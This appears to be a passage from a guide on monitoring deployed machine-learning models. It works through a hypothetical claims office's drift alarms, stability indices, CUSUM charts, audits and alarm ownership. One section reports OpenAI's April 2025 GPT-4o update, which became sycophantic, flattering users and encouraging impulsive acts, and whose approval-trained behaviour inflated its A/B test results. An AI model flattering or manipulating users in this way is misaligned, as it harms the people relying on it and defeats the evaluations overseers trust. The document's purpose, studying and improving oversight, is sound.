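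*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides some evidence on which signals are worth monitoring. It followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The systems predicted clinical deterioration, sepsis, a diagnosis and the outcome after a scan. In all four, *calibration*, the match between predicted risks and what actually happens, got worse. One measure of calibration is the calibration slope, which should be about 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For the deterioration model, the slope fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. The AUC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen almost no change in the first six months,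 although any threshold set on the predicted risk was already coming to correspond to a different actual risk.

The best early signs of falling calibration were missing input fields and late data. Calibration fell as more fields went missing, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42, and in three of the four systems it also fell as data arrived later. Changes in patient demographics had coefficients between −0.03 and −0.06, too weak to distinguish from zero. In the two systems that recorded it, the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear link with calibration either. These are associations from four systems at one organisation, and they don't prove that missing fields caused the decline. Still, counting missing fields takes almost no effort, and the claims office could start right away.

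The office could also compare its model with others. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, describes a method for monitoring a commercial model that detects brain bleeds. The method runs five independent models alongside the commercial one and treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It doesn't require correct answers or access to the inside of the vendor's model, but it will miss an error if all six models make it.

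### Why confirmed outcomes mislead

It is tempting to treat the first three signals as stopgaps until the real outcomes arrive. But outcomes have problems of their own.

Correct answers can arrive long after a decision is made. At the organisation that Kopanitsa studied, staff usually knew within one to three days whether a patient had needed intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. Banks wait longer because they usually define default as three missed payments in a 12-month cycle (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*). A bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% therefore has to wait a year to find out whether about five of them default.

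The office also learns outcomes mainly for the cases that the model flagged. Doctors call this problem *verification bias*. If only patients with a positive test have a biopsy, nobody finds the tumours that the test missed. Suppose tip-offs later expose one in ten of the invalid claims that the office pays. Before the update, the office would know of 160 invalid claims that it had flagged and 4 that it had missed, an apparent catch rate of 98%. After the update, it would know of 100 that it had flagged and 10 that it had missed, an apparent rate of 91%. The true rate would have fallen from 80% to 50%. Appeals don't help the office find the claims it missed, because a claimant who is wrongly paid has no reason to complain.

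Acting on a warning can also prevent the outcome that the model predicted. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, which is correct for patients who get no follow-up. If all 100 get appointments and this prevents a third of the returns, 20 patients come back instead of 30, and the model seems to overestimate the risk. If the hospital lowered the scores in response, doctors would book fewer appointments and more patients would return.

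Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such actions confounding medical interventions. The claims office has a milder version of this problem. If it asks flagged claimants for more documents, some dishonest ones will withdraw. The office will close those claims without recording that they were invalid, so the model's correct flags would be counted as errors.

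Feng and colleagues simulated how this affects monitoring. They made the hospital model less accurate after the 500th patient and compared several methods of detecting the change. A naive method, which used the recorded outcomes without allowing for the doctors' actions, was the fastest when the change affected every patient but among the slowest in other simulations. It was fast partly because its measure of the model's performance had already dropped when doctors began to act on the scores. The methods that allowed for the doctors' actions were more consistent, and the most sensitive of them checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients.

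One remedy is for a hospital to assign follow-up partly at random, with known probabilities, and weight each patient's outcome by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. The weighted results estimate how the model would perform if its scores had not influenced anyone's care. In the simulations, randomising sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without follow-up, because there were fewer of them. Withholding an appointment at random is also hard to justify when a doctor thinks the patient needs it. Randomising is easier for the claims office, which can read a random sample of paid claims without harming anyone.

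### The stability index

Banks had the problem of late outcomes long before language models, and many of them use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether their applicants or scores have changed. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share in each band now, pⱼ, with the share when the bank built the model, qⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ).

The index is zero if the shares are identical. A common rule of thumb, which du Pisanie and colleagues trace to Lewis, treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small one and anything above that as substantial. (*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for medical data, puts the upper line at 0.2.)

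The claims office might use two bands, flagged and not flagged. The flagged share fell from 6.5% to 2.96%, so the other share rose from 93.5% to 97.04%, and the index is

(0.0296 − 0.065) × ln(0.0296/0.065) + (0.9704 − 0.935) × ln(0.9704/0.935) ≈ 0.028 + 0.001 = 0.029.

That value is less than a third of the first alarm threshold, 0.1, so the rule of thumb classes this as no substantial change, even though more than half of the flags have disappeared and the office is paying 60 more invalid claims a month. The index would not reach 0.1 until the number of flags fell from 650 to about 108.

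The reason is that each term depends on how many percentage points a band has gained or lost, and a band that starts with 6.5% of claims has few to lose. Splitting the scores more finely can help. Suppose the office uses five bands, and the update lowered scores across the whole range:

| Score | Before | After | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 40% | 58% | 0.067 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
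| 0.40 to 0.59 | 18% | 11% | 0.034 |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | 10.5% | 8.04% | 0.007 |
| 0.80 or more | 6.5% | 2.96% | 0.028 |
| All claims | 100% | 100% | 0.147 |

The index is now about 0.15, which counts as a small change under the rule. Most of the increase comes from claims that were never near the threshold. If the update had moved only the claims just above 0.80 into the band below, the five-band index would have been about 0.04. The office would have paid the same invalid claims, but the chart would not have signaled a change.

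Extra bands never lower the index, but they add noise, which matters for small groups. If 100 claims with handwritten receipts are divided into ten bands that should each hold a tenth of them, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time, even if nothing had changed. And if a band is empty in one period but not the other, the index is infinite.

A fixed alarm line doesn't adjust for any of this. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a result from Yurdakul and Naranjo: when nothing has changed, the rescaled index follows a known distribution (chi-square), so an analyst can calculate a limit for any number of claims and bands. With two bands and 10,000 claims in each month, the index would exceed about 0.0008 by chance only one time in twenty. The office's 0.029 is nearly 40 times that. The calculation has to allow for chance in both months. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring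 for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) reports that, with samples of equal size, allowing for chance in only one of them raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

When there are very many cases, a statistical limit has the opposite fault and flags changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers. When the bank built its credit model, 50% of its customers were men, and now 50.5% are. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, but hardly anyone would rebuild a credit model because of a half-point difference.

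For the claims office, a more useful measure is one that du Pisanie and Visagie proposed, which compares the largest *relative* change in any band with a limit that the business chooses. The flagged share has fallen by 54%, which would exceed any sensible limit. They also suggest measuring how far the two distributions overlap, because this is easy to explain to people without statistical training. Here the overlap is 96%, which looks reassuring despite the fall in the flagged share, so the office should not rely on it. It should chart the flagged share directly, because its threshold acts on that part of the distribution.

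### Adding up the daily shortfall

A monthly figure can show a change as much as 30 days late. If claims are spread evenly over a 30-day month, the office flags an average of 21.7 claims a day before the update and 9.9 after it. Before the update, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 4.5, so one day with 15 flags could easily be chance, but a week of such days would be strong evidence of a change. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect such a run by adding up the daily shortfalls.

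Let xₜ be the number of flags on day t. The chart starts at zero, and each day the office calculates

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + 21.7 − xₜ − 5.9).

The chart adds each day's shortfall below 21.7 to the total. The 5.9 is an *allowance*, a daily shortfall that the office ignores so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. Here it is half the drop the office wants to catch. If the total would go below zero, the chart resets it to zero, which stops a run of busy days from hiding a later fall. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds 22.5, or five standard deviations.

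Suppose the update takes effect on Monday and the next four days bring 11, 8, 10 and 9 flags:

| Day | Flags | Shortfall less allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 5.8 | 18.4 |
| Thursday | 9 | 6.8 | 25.2 |

The alarm comes on Thursday. After the update, the total rises by 5.9 a day on average, so it takes about four days to pass 22.5. In four days the office pays about 8 more invalid claims than it would have before the update. If it waited until the end of the month, it would pay 60 more.

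A simpler rule would have done almost as well here. If the office raised an alarm whenever a single day's flags fell more than three standard deviations below the average, to 8 or fewer, it would wait about three days for the alarm. The CUSUM chart detects small changes faster if the office chooses a smaller allowance. With an allowance of 2.25, half a standard deviation, the chart would detect a fall from 21.7 flags to 17.2 in about ten days, compared with about three months for the single-day rule, but it would raise a false alarm roughly every two and a half years. An allowance of 5.9 gives almost no false alarms, but the chart could then take about seven months to detect that fall.

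These figures assume that only chance makes one day differ from another. Real offices get fewer claims on Sundays and many more after a storm. The office should therefore chart the share of claims flagged, compare each day with the same day of earlier weeks, and calculate the standard deviation from its own records. It also needs a second chart for rises, because this one would stay at zero if an update doubled the flags.

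Both charts track only the number of flags, so they stay flat if the new version flags the same number of claims but chooses them less accurately.

### What a random audit adds and costs

A random audit is meant to find invalid claims that the office paid without reading. Of the claims paid this way, 40 of 9,350 were invalid in the month before the update and 100 of 9,704 in the month after.

| Audits a month | Invalid claims expected before | Invalid claims expected after | Time at half an hour a file |
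|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 100 hours |
| 2,000 | 8.6 | 20.6 | 1,000 hours |

The office learns very little from one month of 200 audits. It would find no invalid claims in about 42% of months before the update and about 13% after it. Finding none is weak reassurance, because it is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, 140 of 9,350 claims would be invalid, which is more than the office is missing even after the update.

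With 2,000 audits, the office could set its alarm at 15 invalid claims. An unchanged system would reach that number in about 3 months out of 100, and the updated one in about 90 out of 100. The estimate of missed claims would still be rough. Each invalid claim found after the update represents about 4.9 in the whole month, so finding 21 would suggest 102 missed claims, with a 95% range of about 63 to 156. The audits would also take 1,000 hours of reading, which is the work of six or seven full-time examiners, in an office whose examiners now read 650 files a month.

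An office that can afford only 200 audits can pool them over ten months, which is enough to judge the system's general health but far too slow to catch an update. It can also choose better claims to audit. If the update kept the claims in the same order by score, the 60 newly missed invalid claims are all among the 354 that now score between about 0.72 and 0.80. A random 200 of those 354 would contain about 34 invalid claims, compared with an expected 2 in a random 200 of all paid claims.

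A sensible plan would be to draw, say, 150 of the month's audits at random from the claims just below the threshold and 50 at random from the rest. The office then weights each result by one divided by that claim's chance of selection, as in the hospital example. The 50 are needed because an update that changes the order of the claims may give the worst misses very low scores, and audits near the threshold would never reach them.

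The office should also start these checks before anything goes wrong, because it can interpret the 34 invalid claims only if it knows how many it used to find just below the threshold. Medicine has no agreed method to copy. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists how to audit calibration when correct answers are late or scarce among its open research questions.

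### The claim that 91% of models degrade

People who argue for monitoring often say that 91% of AI models get worse over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which paired four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, a boosted model and a small neural network) with each of 32 datasets, giving 128 pairs. The datasets covered weather in Basel (two), patient delays at outpatient clinics (four), flight delays at American airports (15) and closing share prices (11).

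For each pair they ran 20,000 simulations. In each one they trained the model on a year of data up to a random date, then tested it, unchanged, on data from a later date. They divided its mean squared error at the later date by its error at the start. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as when it was new. They report degradation in 91% of the pairs.

So the figure is a proportion of 128 experimental pairs of model and data set, none of which was a system that an organisation had deployed. The pairs are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 data sets come from airports or share prices, and each set is used four times, once for each type of model. Share prices are an especially hard test for some of these models. A random forest predicts by averaging values from its training data, so it fails when a share rises above every price in that data.

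The paper reports the 91% without giving a threshold for how much worse a model had to become to be counted. Elsewhere it treats a model as still accurate while its squared error is less than double the original. Doubling the squared error makes the typical error about 41% larger, so a temperature forecast that was typically off by 1 degree would be off by 1.4. That increase could be trivial or serious depending on what the forecast is used to decide, and the experiment didn't include any decisions.

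The bigger limitation for the claims office is that the study covers models that stayed the same while the world changed, so it offers no evidence about silent updates. It is closer to the situation of a customer who has pinned a snapshot, though all four models predicted numbers from tables and none was a language model. Such a customer has a reason to keep checking, but can't use the study to estimate how fast their own model will decline.

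Vela and colleagues found that, on the same weather data, a neural network worked well for about a year and then failed badly, while a linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Some models also kept their accuracy despite clear drift in the data. The researchers conclude that data drift alone is not enough to explain a model's failure or to decide when to check it.

### When the inputs change and accuracy doesn't

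Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about input alarms. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) warns that methods which watch the inputs are vulnerable to benign drift, meaning changes in the data that make no difference to the model. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, explains that a classifier uses only some of the information in an image, so a new scanner can change every picture in ways that a statistical test detects easily but that don't affect the classifier. A change in the images can also leave a model's outputs almost the same and later cause it to fail for one group of patients.

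*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested detectors on chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19. Tracking the model's performance was a poor way to detect that the images had changed. The paper presents this as a reason to monitor the inputs as well, particularly where correct answers are expensive to obtain. But if performance can hold steady while the images change, an alarm about the images is weak evidence that performance has fallen. Kopanitsa's results fit this. The make-up of the patient population hardly tracked the loss of calibration, while missing and late data did, perhaps because a model can cope better with a different mix of patients than with incomplete records.

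The objection is right about what an input alarm proves, and a customer who stopped the system at every alarm would stop it far too often. The alarms are still worth keeping because they can show the office which claims to audit. Suppose the inputs show that claims for electric bicycles have risen from almost none to 300 a month. The office can have examiners read 50 of the paid ones, which takes about 25 hours. If the model misses invalid bicycle claims no more often than other kinds, the examiners will probably find none, but if a tenth of the paid bicycle claims are invalid, they should find about five.

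## Make the dashboard lead to action

The alarm about electric bicycles helps the claims office only if somebody arranges for examiners to read the 50 paid claims. That requires the data behind the alarm to be current and the alarm to reach a particular person who knows what to do next and has time to do it. A dashboard can look normal even when one of these conditions isn't met.

### Charts that stay calm when they shouldn't

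Suppose the program that copies the model's scores to the dashboard stops on a Friday, and the dashboard keeps showing that day's count of 22 flagged claims. If a vendor update the following week cut the real figure to 10 a day, the chart would still show 22. The failure would appear as an unusually steady line. The office's daily count normally has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so three identical counts in a row happen by chance only about once in 220 tries, and five in a row about once in 36,000.

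A partial loss of data is harder to spot because the line on the chart still moves up and down. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run models, describes a data field that had been missing half its values for a long time. If one of the claims office's four branches stopped sending data, the count of flagged claims would fall by about a quarter, and an analyst might blame the model. Showing the number of claims behind each figure makes this mistake less likely.

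A *rolling baseline* compares the latest figure with a recent average. It adjusts to the seasons, but also to a slow decline. Suppose the number of flagged claims falls by 20 a month from 650, and the alarm sounds when a month is 20% below the average of the previous three. After a year the office flags 410 claims a month, 37% fewer than at the start. But that is only 9% below the previous three months' average of 450, and the alarm has probably not sounded all year. With a fixed baseline of 650, the same limit would trigger it in about the seventh month. A warning sign is a chart that shows change since last month or last quarter but never since the last validation. An office can keep the rolling comparison if it also shows the fixed baseline on the chart and changes that baseline only through a recorded, dated decision.

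Overall figures can hide a change in one group of cases. Suppose 500 of the month's claims concern water damage and the office usually flags 50 of them. An update that cut the 50 to 5 would lower the total from 650 to 605. That drop is less than two standard deviations of the monthly total, so few alarms would go off, but it is nearly seven standard deviations for water damage alone. Outside the dashboard, the change would appear as a run of complaints or odd files about one kind of claim while the overall line stays flat. Separate charts for ten groups would reveal such a change, though each chart would add false alarms.

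A measure can also stop being useful. The office might have started counting unreadable replies because its first model often produced them. If its present model never does, the chart may have been at zero for a year, with nobody remembering why it is there. Signs of this problem include a line stuck at its minimum or maximum and a limit that no one can explain. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, report that when an engineer who had set such limits left the company, colleagues had trouble interpreting them. More seriously, a dashboard built around an old model's faults may have no measure for a new model's faults.

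### Good figures and a bad release

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update passed the company's checks.

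OpenAI had two sets of figures that supported releasing the new version. Its tests on stored questions generally looked good, especially those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had no specific instruction to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

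OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the Model Spec.

So OpenAI had to choose between good figures and a few people's unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' response was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count those ratings. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it has become worse in other ways.

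The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early signals for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the new version in some form for about five days, even though its maker was watching it closely and could reverse it.

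OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat faults such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on human judgement alone, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to early testing and promised to announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so this was a silent update as well as a failure of measurement. These are the company's own accounts, and they omit the test scores, the number of testers and the size of the trial, so an outsider can't tell how strong the warning was.

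The claims office can adopt the commitment about people's judgement fairly easily. An examiner who says that the flagged claims look different this month is in the same position as OpenAI's testers, and her remark won't change the colour of any chart. The dashboard needs a place to record it, and somebody needs to be responsible for looking into it.

### The arithmetic of alarms

After a scare like this, it is natural to add more measures. Suppose the office tracks 40, checks each one daily, and sets every limit so that an unchanged system crosses it on 1% of days. In a year it can expect

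40 × 365 × 0.01 = 146 false alarms.

If one real change occurs that year and sets off one alarm, 1 alarm in 147 (about 0.7%) is true. If the measures vary independently, at least one will sound a false alarm on a third of days.

The office can use fewer measures, or it can sound an alarm only when the same measure crosses its limit two days in a row. If one day's chance variation doesn't affect the next, the probability that a measure falsely crosses its limit on both days is 0.01², or 1 in 10,000.

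| | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 40 measures, alarm on the first crossing | 146 | 0.7% |
| 8 measures, alarm on the first crossing | 29 | 3.3% |
| 40 measures, two days running | 1.5 | 41% |
| 8 measures, two days running | 0.3 | 77% |

Confirmation reduces false alarms far more than cutting the number of measures does, because it squares the small probability of a false alarm. The table slightly understates the share of true alarms in the first row, since a real change usually moves several measures and keeps them moved. If it set off three measures for four days each, 12 of 158 alarms would be true, or about 8%. That is still a poor rate. Confirmation improves it because true alarms tend to persist and most false ones don't.

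Waiting for a second low day before raising an alarm lets more invalid claims through. An unchanged system flags 11 claims or fewer on a little under 1% of days, so the office might choose 11 as its limit. After the update that cut the daily average from 21.7 to 9.9, an alarm that sounds on the first day at or below the limit would take about 1.4 days on average, and one that requires two such days in a row would take about 3.4. The office would pay about four more invalid claims in the extra two days, which seems acceptable for an alarm that people believe.

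For a smaller change, waiting for two crossings in a row takes too long. If the average fell only to 17.2, the first crossing would come after about two weeks, but two in a row would take more than six months. A chart that adds up the daily shortfalls works better for such changes. With only eight measures, the office could also rerun its golden set whenever one of them crosses its limit, which would mean about 29 reruns a year instead of 146. A rerun gives an answer the same day, though only about the vendor's model.

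Real days aren't independent either. A storm can bring unusual claims for most of a week, and one broken feed can set off ten measures at once. The average number of first crossings is still 146, but they arrive in bunches, and the two-day rule removes fewer of them than the table shows. Grouping alarms that start together, so that one person gets one message, removes some of the bunching.

### What people do with the alarms

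An analyst who dismissed all 147 alarms unread would be right 146 times. The analyst would have learned from experience that the alarms are nearly always wrong, so it would be unfair to call the dismissals lazy.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* found that the engineers complained about false alarms more than anything else. One said that people ignore most alerts and that 90% need no immediate action. The same engineer could recall only one critical alarm in years, which had meant getting up in the middle of the night. In some teams, people silenced alarms because there were too many. Engineers in several companies took turns being responsible for the models for a week or two. At one company, newcomers began by shadowing a colleague because they found the first turns so bewildering.

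None of the engineers said that their company had solved the problem. One said that calculating a measure is easy, but nobody knows what value should trigger an alarm. Another company had built a tool that records which alarms people acted on and uses the record to filter out unhelpful ones. That could work well for plainly useless alarms, but if engineers have wrongly ignored a type of alarm, such a tool may hide the next one of that type.

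The study covers 18 engineers, and Shankar and Garcia appear to draw on the same interviews, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other. The interviews also predate current language models. Most of the engineers could retrain a model or go back to an older one, and some said slow drift hardly worried them because they retrained so often. The claims office rents its model and can do neither, so it has more reason to worry about slow drift.

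A more recent survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It covered 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine learning systems, 70% of whom had met problems in systems already in use. Respondents found alarm limits hard to set and said that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. The researchers recruited them mostly through LinkedIn messages and a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 35% lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use had no monitoring.

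People may stop paying attention when too few alarms are true. They may also develop *automation complacency*, the habit of checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. Examiners who read claims about duplicate invoices are especially prone to this because the model rarely errs on them. Override counts may not reveal the problem, because an examiner who clears claims without reading them produces the same count as one who carefully reads a batch of sound claims.

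### Nobody's alarm

At the claims office, an alarm without an owner might go to a mailbox that six people can read, and each may assume that one of the others will deal with it. The sign of this problem is an alarm that several people have opened and none has answered. An alarm can also have an owner but no agreed response. The sign then is that the same red figure appears in the weekly meeting minutes for the fifth time, beside a promise to keep watching it.

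Both problems came up when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people in the field what makes monitoring hard. Its March 2026 report, by Rao and colleagues, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held the previous spring with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Besides the participant who was unsure what the plan was for an anomaly, another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others asked who is responsible for resolving incidents and whether anyone had established a baseline.

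The workshops are good evidence that informed people lack answers to these questions. They can't show how many organisations have the problem, because the participants were not a random sample and the organisers worked from notes.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers, surveys of practitioners and the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Thirty sources reported organisational problems such as unclear responsibility and missing skills, but only ten offered anything to help with them. The only problem reported more often was finding the cause of a fault (31 sources). By contrast, 15 sources complained about alarm limits and the quality of alarms, and 19 offered a remedy. These counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that more tools are available for work that software can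 do. The review also found that software usually detected the problem and sent the alarm, while people mostly had to read the dashboard and investigate.

There is also little evidence that the tools help. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45, mostly vendors' websites, gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in a live system. One vendor, Sentry, reports that its product helps engineers resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but the review found no formal evaluation behind this. Few evaluations examined how the tools affected their users or the business. In healthcare, a review by Andersen and colleagues, cited by Naveed and colleagues, found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring AI.

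A customer who buys a dashboard has therefore bought detection, which may work well, and still has to supply the rest.

### Give each measure an owner, a limit, an action and a deadline

The owner should be a named person with a deputy. The limit should come from the office's own records of ordinary months. The action should be something the owner has the authority to do and can finish, such as "rerun the golden set" rather than "investigate", which is too vague. The deadline should reflect the harm of waiting. Each day after the update adds about two invalid claims, so a week's delay adds about 14.

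Part of the office's dashboard might look like this:

| Measure | Owner | Limit | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged in a day | Claims analyst | 11 or fewer, or 33 or more, two days running | Rerun the golden set | Next working day |
| Invalid claims caught in the golden set | Manager responsible for the model | 154 or fewer of 200 | Take the result to the head of claims with a proposed threshold | Same day |
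| Replies the parser can't read | Software engineer | More than 5 in a day | Send those claims to examiners and find the cause | 4 hours |
| Claims with missing fields | Intake manager | Twice the usual share | Check the claim form and the branches that sent them | 2 working days |
| Time since the data last arrived | Data engineer | 24 hours | Blank the affected charts and count flagged claims by hand until the feed works | 1 working day |
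| Examiners' reports that something looks odd | Senior examiner | Two in a week about the same kind of claim | Read 20 recent claims of that kind, including paid ones | 3 working days |

The limit of 154 is lower than the usual 160 because a few results change whenever the office reruns an unchanged model. With a limit of 160, about half of all reruns would raise an alarm. A new version still has to catch 160 before the office adopts it. The alarm for unreadable replies does not need a second day of results, because the fault is unambiguous and each affected claim may go to the wrong place immediately.

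A firm limit also prevents arguments about whether a decline matters, because a system that falls below the limit is broken by definition. Some of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* worked to agreed minimum standards, such as 95% accuracy for a system that classifies images.

The row for late data covers the frozen feed. A chart without fresh data should go blank, because an old number looks the same as a new one. The program that sends the alarms can also fail, and the lack of alarms then makes every chart seem normal. A simple precaution is to have the program send a test message each morning to the person on duty, who reports a failure if the message doesn't arrive.

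Adding a measure should require filling in the whole row. An office should remove an existing measure from the dashboard if its owner can't say what anyone would do differently after the figure doubled. An office that starts with 40 measures may be able to fill in fewer than ten rows. Its register of controls is the best guide to which measures it can't do without. If a rented model's threshold depends on a behaviour that no remaining measure covers, the office has removed too many measures.

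### Plant a fault and see what happens

Even with a complete table, an alarm may go unanswered because the owner is on leave with no deputy or the mailbox is full. The office can test the response by planting a fault. It takes a copy of yesterday's scores, lowers each one as the update did, and feeds the copy to the dashboard for two days while the real claims go through as usual. The flagged count should fall to about 10 a day. The office then records whether the alarm sounded, whether it reached the analyst, whether the analyst reran the golden set, and how long each step took. One senior manager needs to know about the test so that the office doesn't switch off a healthy model. Somebody also has to watch the real figures during the test, because the dashboard isn't showing them.

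Different faults test different parts of the chain. Stopping the feed tests the alarm for missing data. Lowering only the scores of water-damage claims tests whether the averages hide a change in one group, and lowering all the scores slightly each week tests whether comparison with the baseline reveals a gradual decline.

Passing a few tests is weak evidence that the chain works. If the chain fails one time in five, four planted faults a year have a 59% chance of exposing the problem. Four clean results are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 50%, and twelve with a rate as high as about 22%. A single failure is much more informative, because it usually reveals something the office can repair that week.

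The office can test its examiners' attention in a similar way by placing a few invented invalid claims among those the model has flagged. It should tell staff that it does this, but not when, and it has to block payment on the invented claims and leave them out of its statistics. If examiners clear several that they would once have caught, they probably need a smaller workload or a change of task. If the office punished people over the results, they would learn to look for invented claims instead of reading real ones.

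### Keep the unused measures in a log

Experienced engineers may object that a measure with no action attached can still help to explain a fault later, and the interviews support them. Shankar and Garcia report that engineers stressed recording data at every stage for later debugging, and found faults by comparing groups of cases. Experienced engineers prefer sorting through alarms themselves to silencing them, because even a false alarm can show someone who knows the system how it is behaving. Old alarms also help the person on duty judge whether a new one of the same type needs attention.

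The office should keep recording the measure but stop it from raising alarms. Suppose it keeps eight measures on the dashboard and records the other 32 in a log. On an ordinary day, an odd value in the log is almost certainly due to chance. Once the office has confirmed that something has changed, it can look up that day's 32 logged values. Only about 0.3 of them would be expected to be odd by chance, so if five are odd and all five concern photographs, the analyst can start by investigating photographs.

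Some metrics serve only to protect the people who track them. An engineer quoted in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* tracked certain metrics mainly to explain a drop in performance if anyone asked, and doubted that they would ever prevent one. Such an explanation is of some use to an auditor or a claimant, but a log can provide it as well as a dashboard can.

Respondents to the 2025 survey by Naveed and colleagues said that the volume of logged data strained their storage. Claims files also contain medical details that the office shouldn't copy without a reason. For most of the 32 measures, the office can therefore keep the daily figures and discard the claim-level data after a fixed period. That period has to be longer than the slowest appeal so that the evidence still exists when a claimant asks for it.

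## Set a review schedule and decide what each review must do

An alarm sounds only when a metric crosses a preset limit. It can miss a problem if the metric changes too slowly, the limit is out of date, or the alarm is broken. In a scheduled review, people examine the whole system on a fixed date, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

### What a review finds that alarms miss

Suppose fraudsters gradually learn to write more convincing claims, and each month the office misses five more invalid claims than the month before. No single month looks unusual, and tests on the golden set don't reveal the problem because its claims are old. Over a year, the office pays 390 more invalid claims than it would have at the starting rate. If it found and corrected the problem at the end of each quarter, and the rise then began again from zero, it would pay 120 more. To notice a change like this, a reviewer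 has to compare recent results with those from the last validation and read some recent claims.

A review can also reveal something a chart of scores can't show: an assumption that has gone out of date while the model stayed the same. When the office set its threshold at 0.80, it accepted that examiners would read about six files just above that score, or three hours' work, for each invalid claim they caught. If the cost of repairs has doubled since then, the office might be willing to spend six hours per invalid claim, and the threshold should be lower.

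If an alarm has not sounded for a year, the system may be stable or the alarm may be broken. The reviewer can check when each alarm last sounded, whether for a real fault or one introduced as a test.

Managers are most likely to skip a review when everything seems to be going well. Two US bank regulators warned against this in guidance on models they issued in 2011. The FDIC (2024), which insures US bank deposits, calls validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. It also warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. After the update, the examiners' reading at the claims office had fallen by more than half, so nobody there had a reason to complain.

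### Calendar reviews and event reviews

Practitioners haven't settled how to time reviews. At workshops Rao and colleagues organised, one participant asked whether the factors that set the pace of monitoring are "event-driven or temporal – maybe both?" Others asked how often to re-evaluate a system and what "continuous" monitoring means.

An event review directs effort to where something has changed, and it can start the same day. Under *Guideline E-23* from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, an institution should review a model when it develops or modifies one, when monitoring reveals a serious error or drift, and when the data change significantly. However, someone has to detect the event first, and the vendor doesn't announce a silent update. Slow change also has no starting date to trigger a review. Staff can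 disagree about whether an event warrants a review, particularly when the vendor has described an update as minor.

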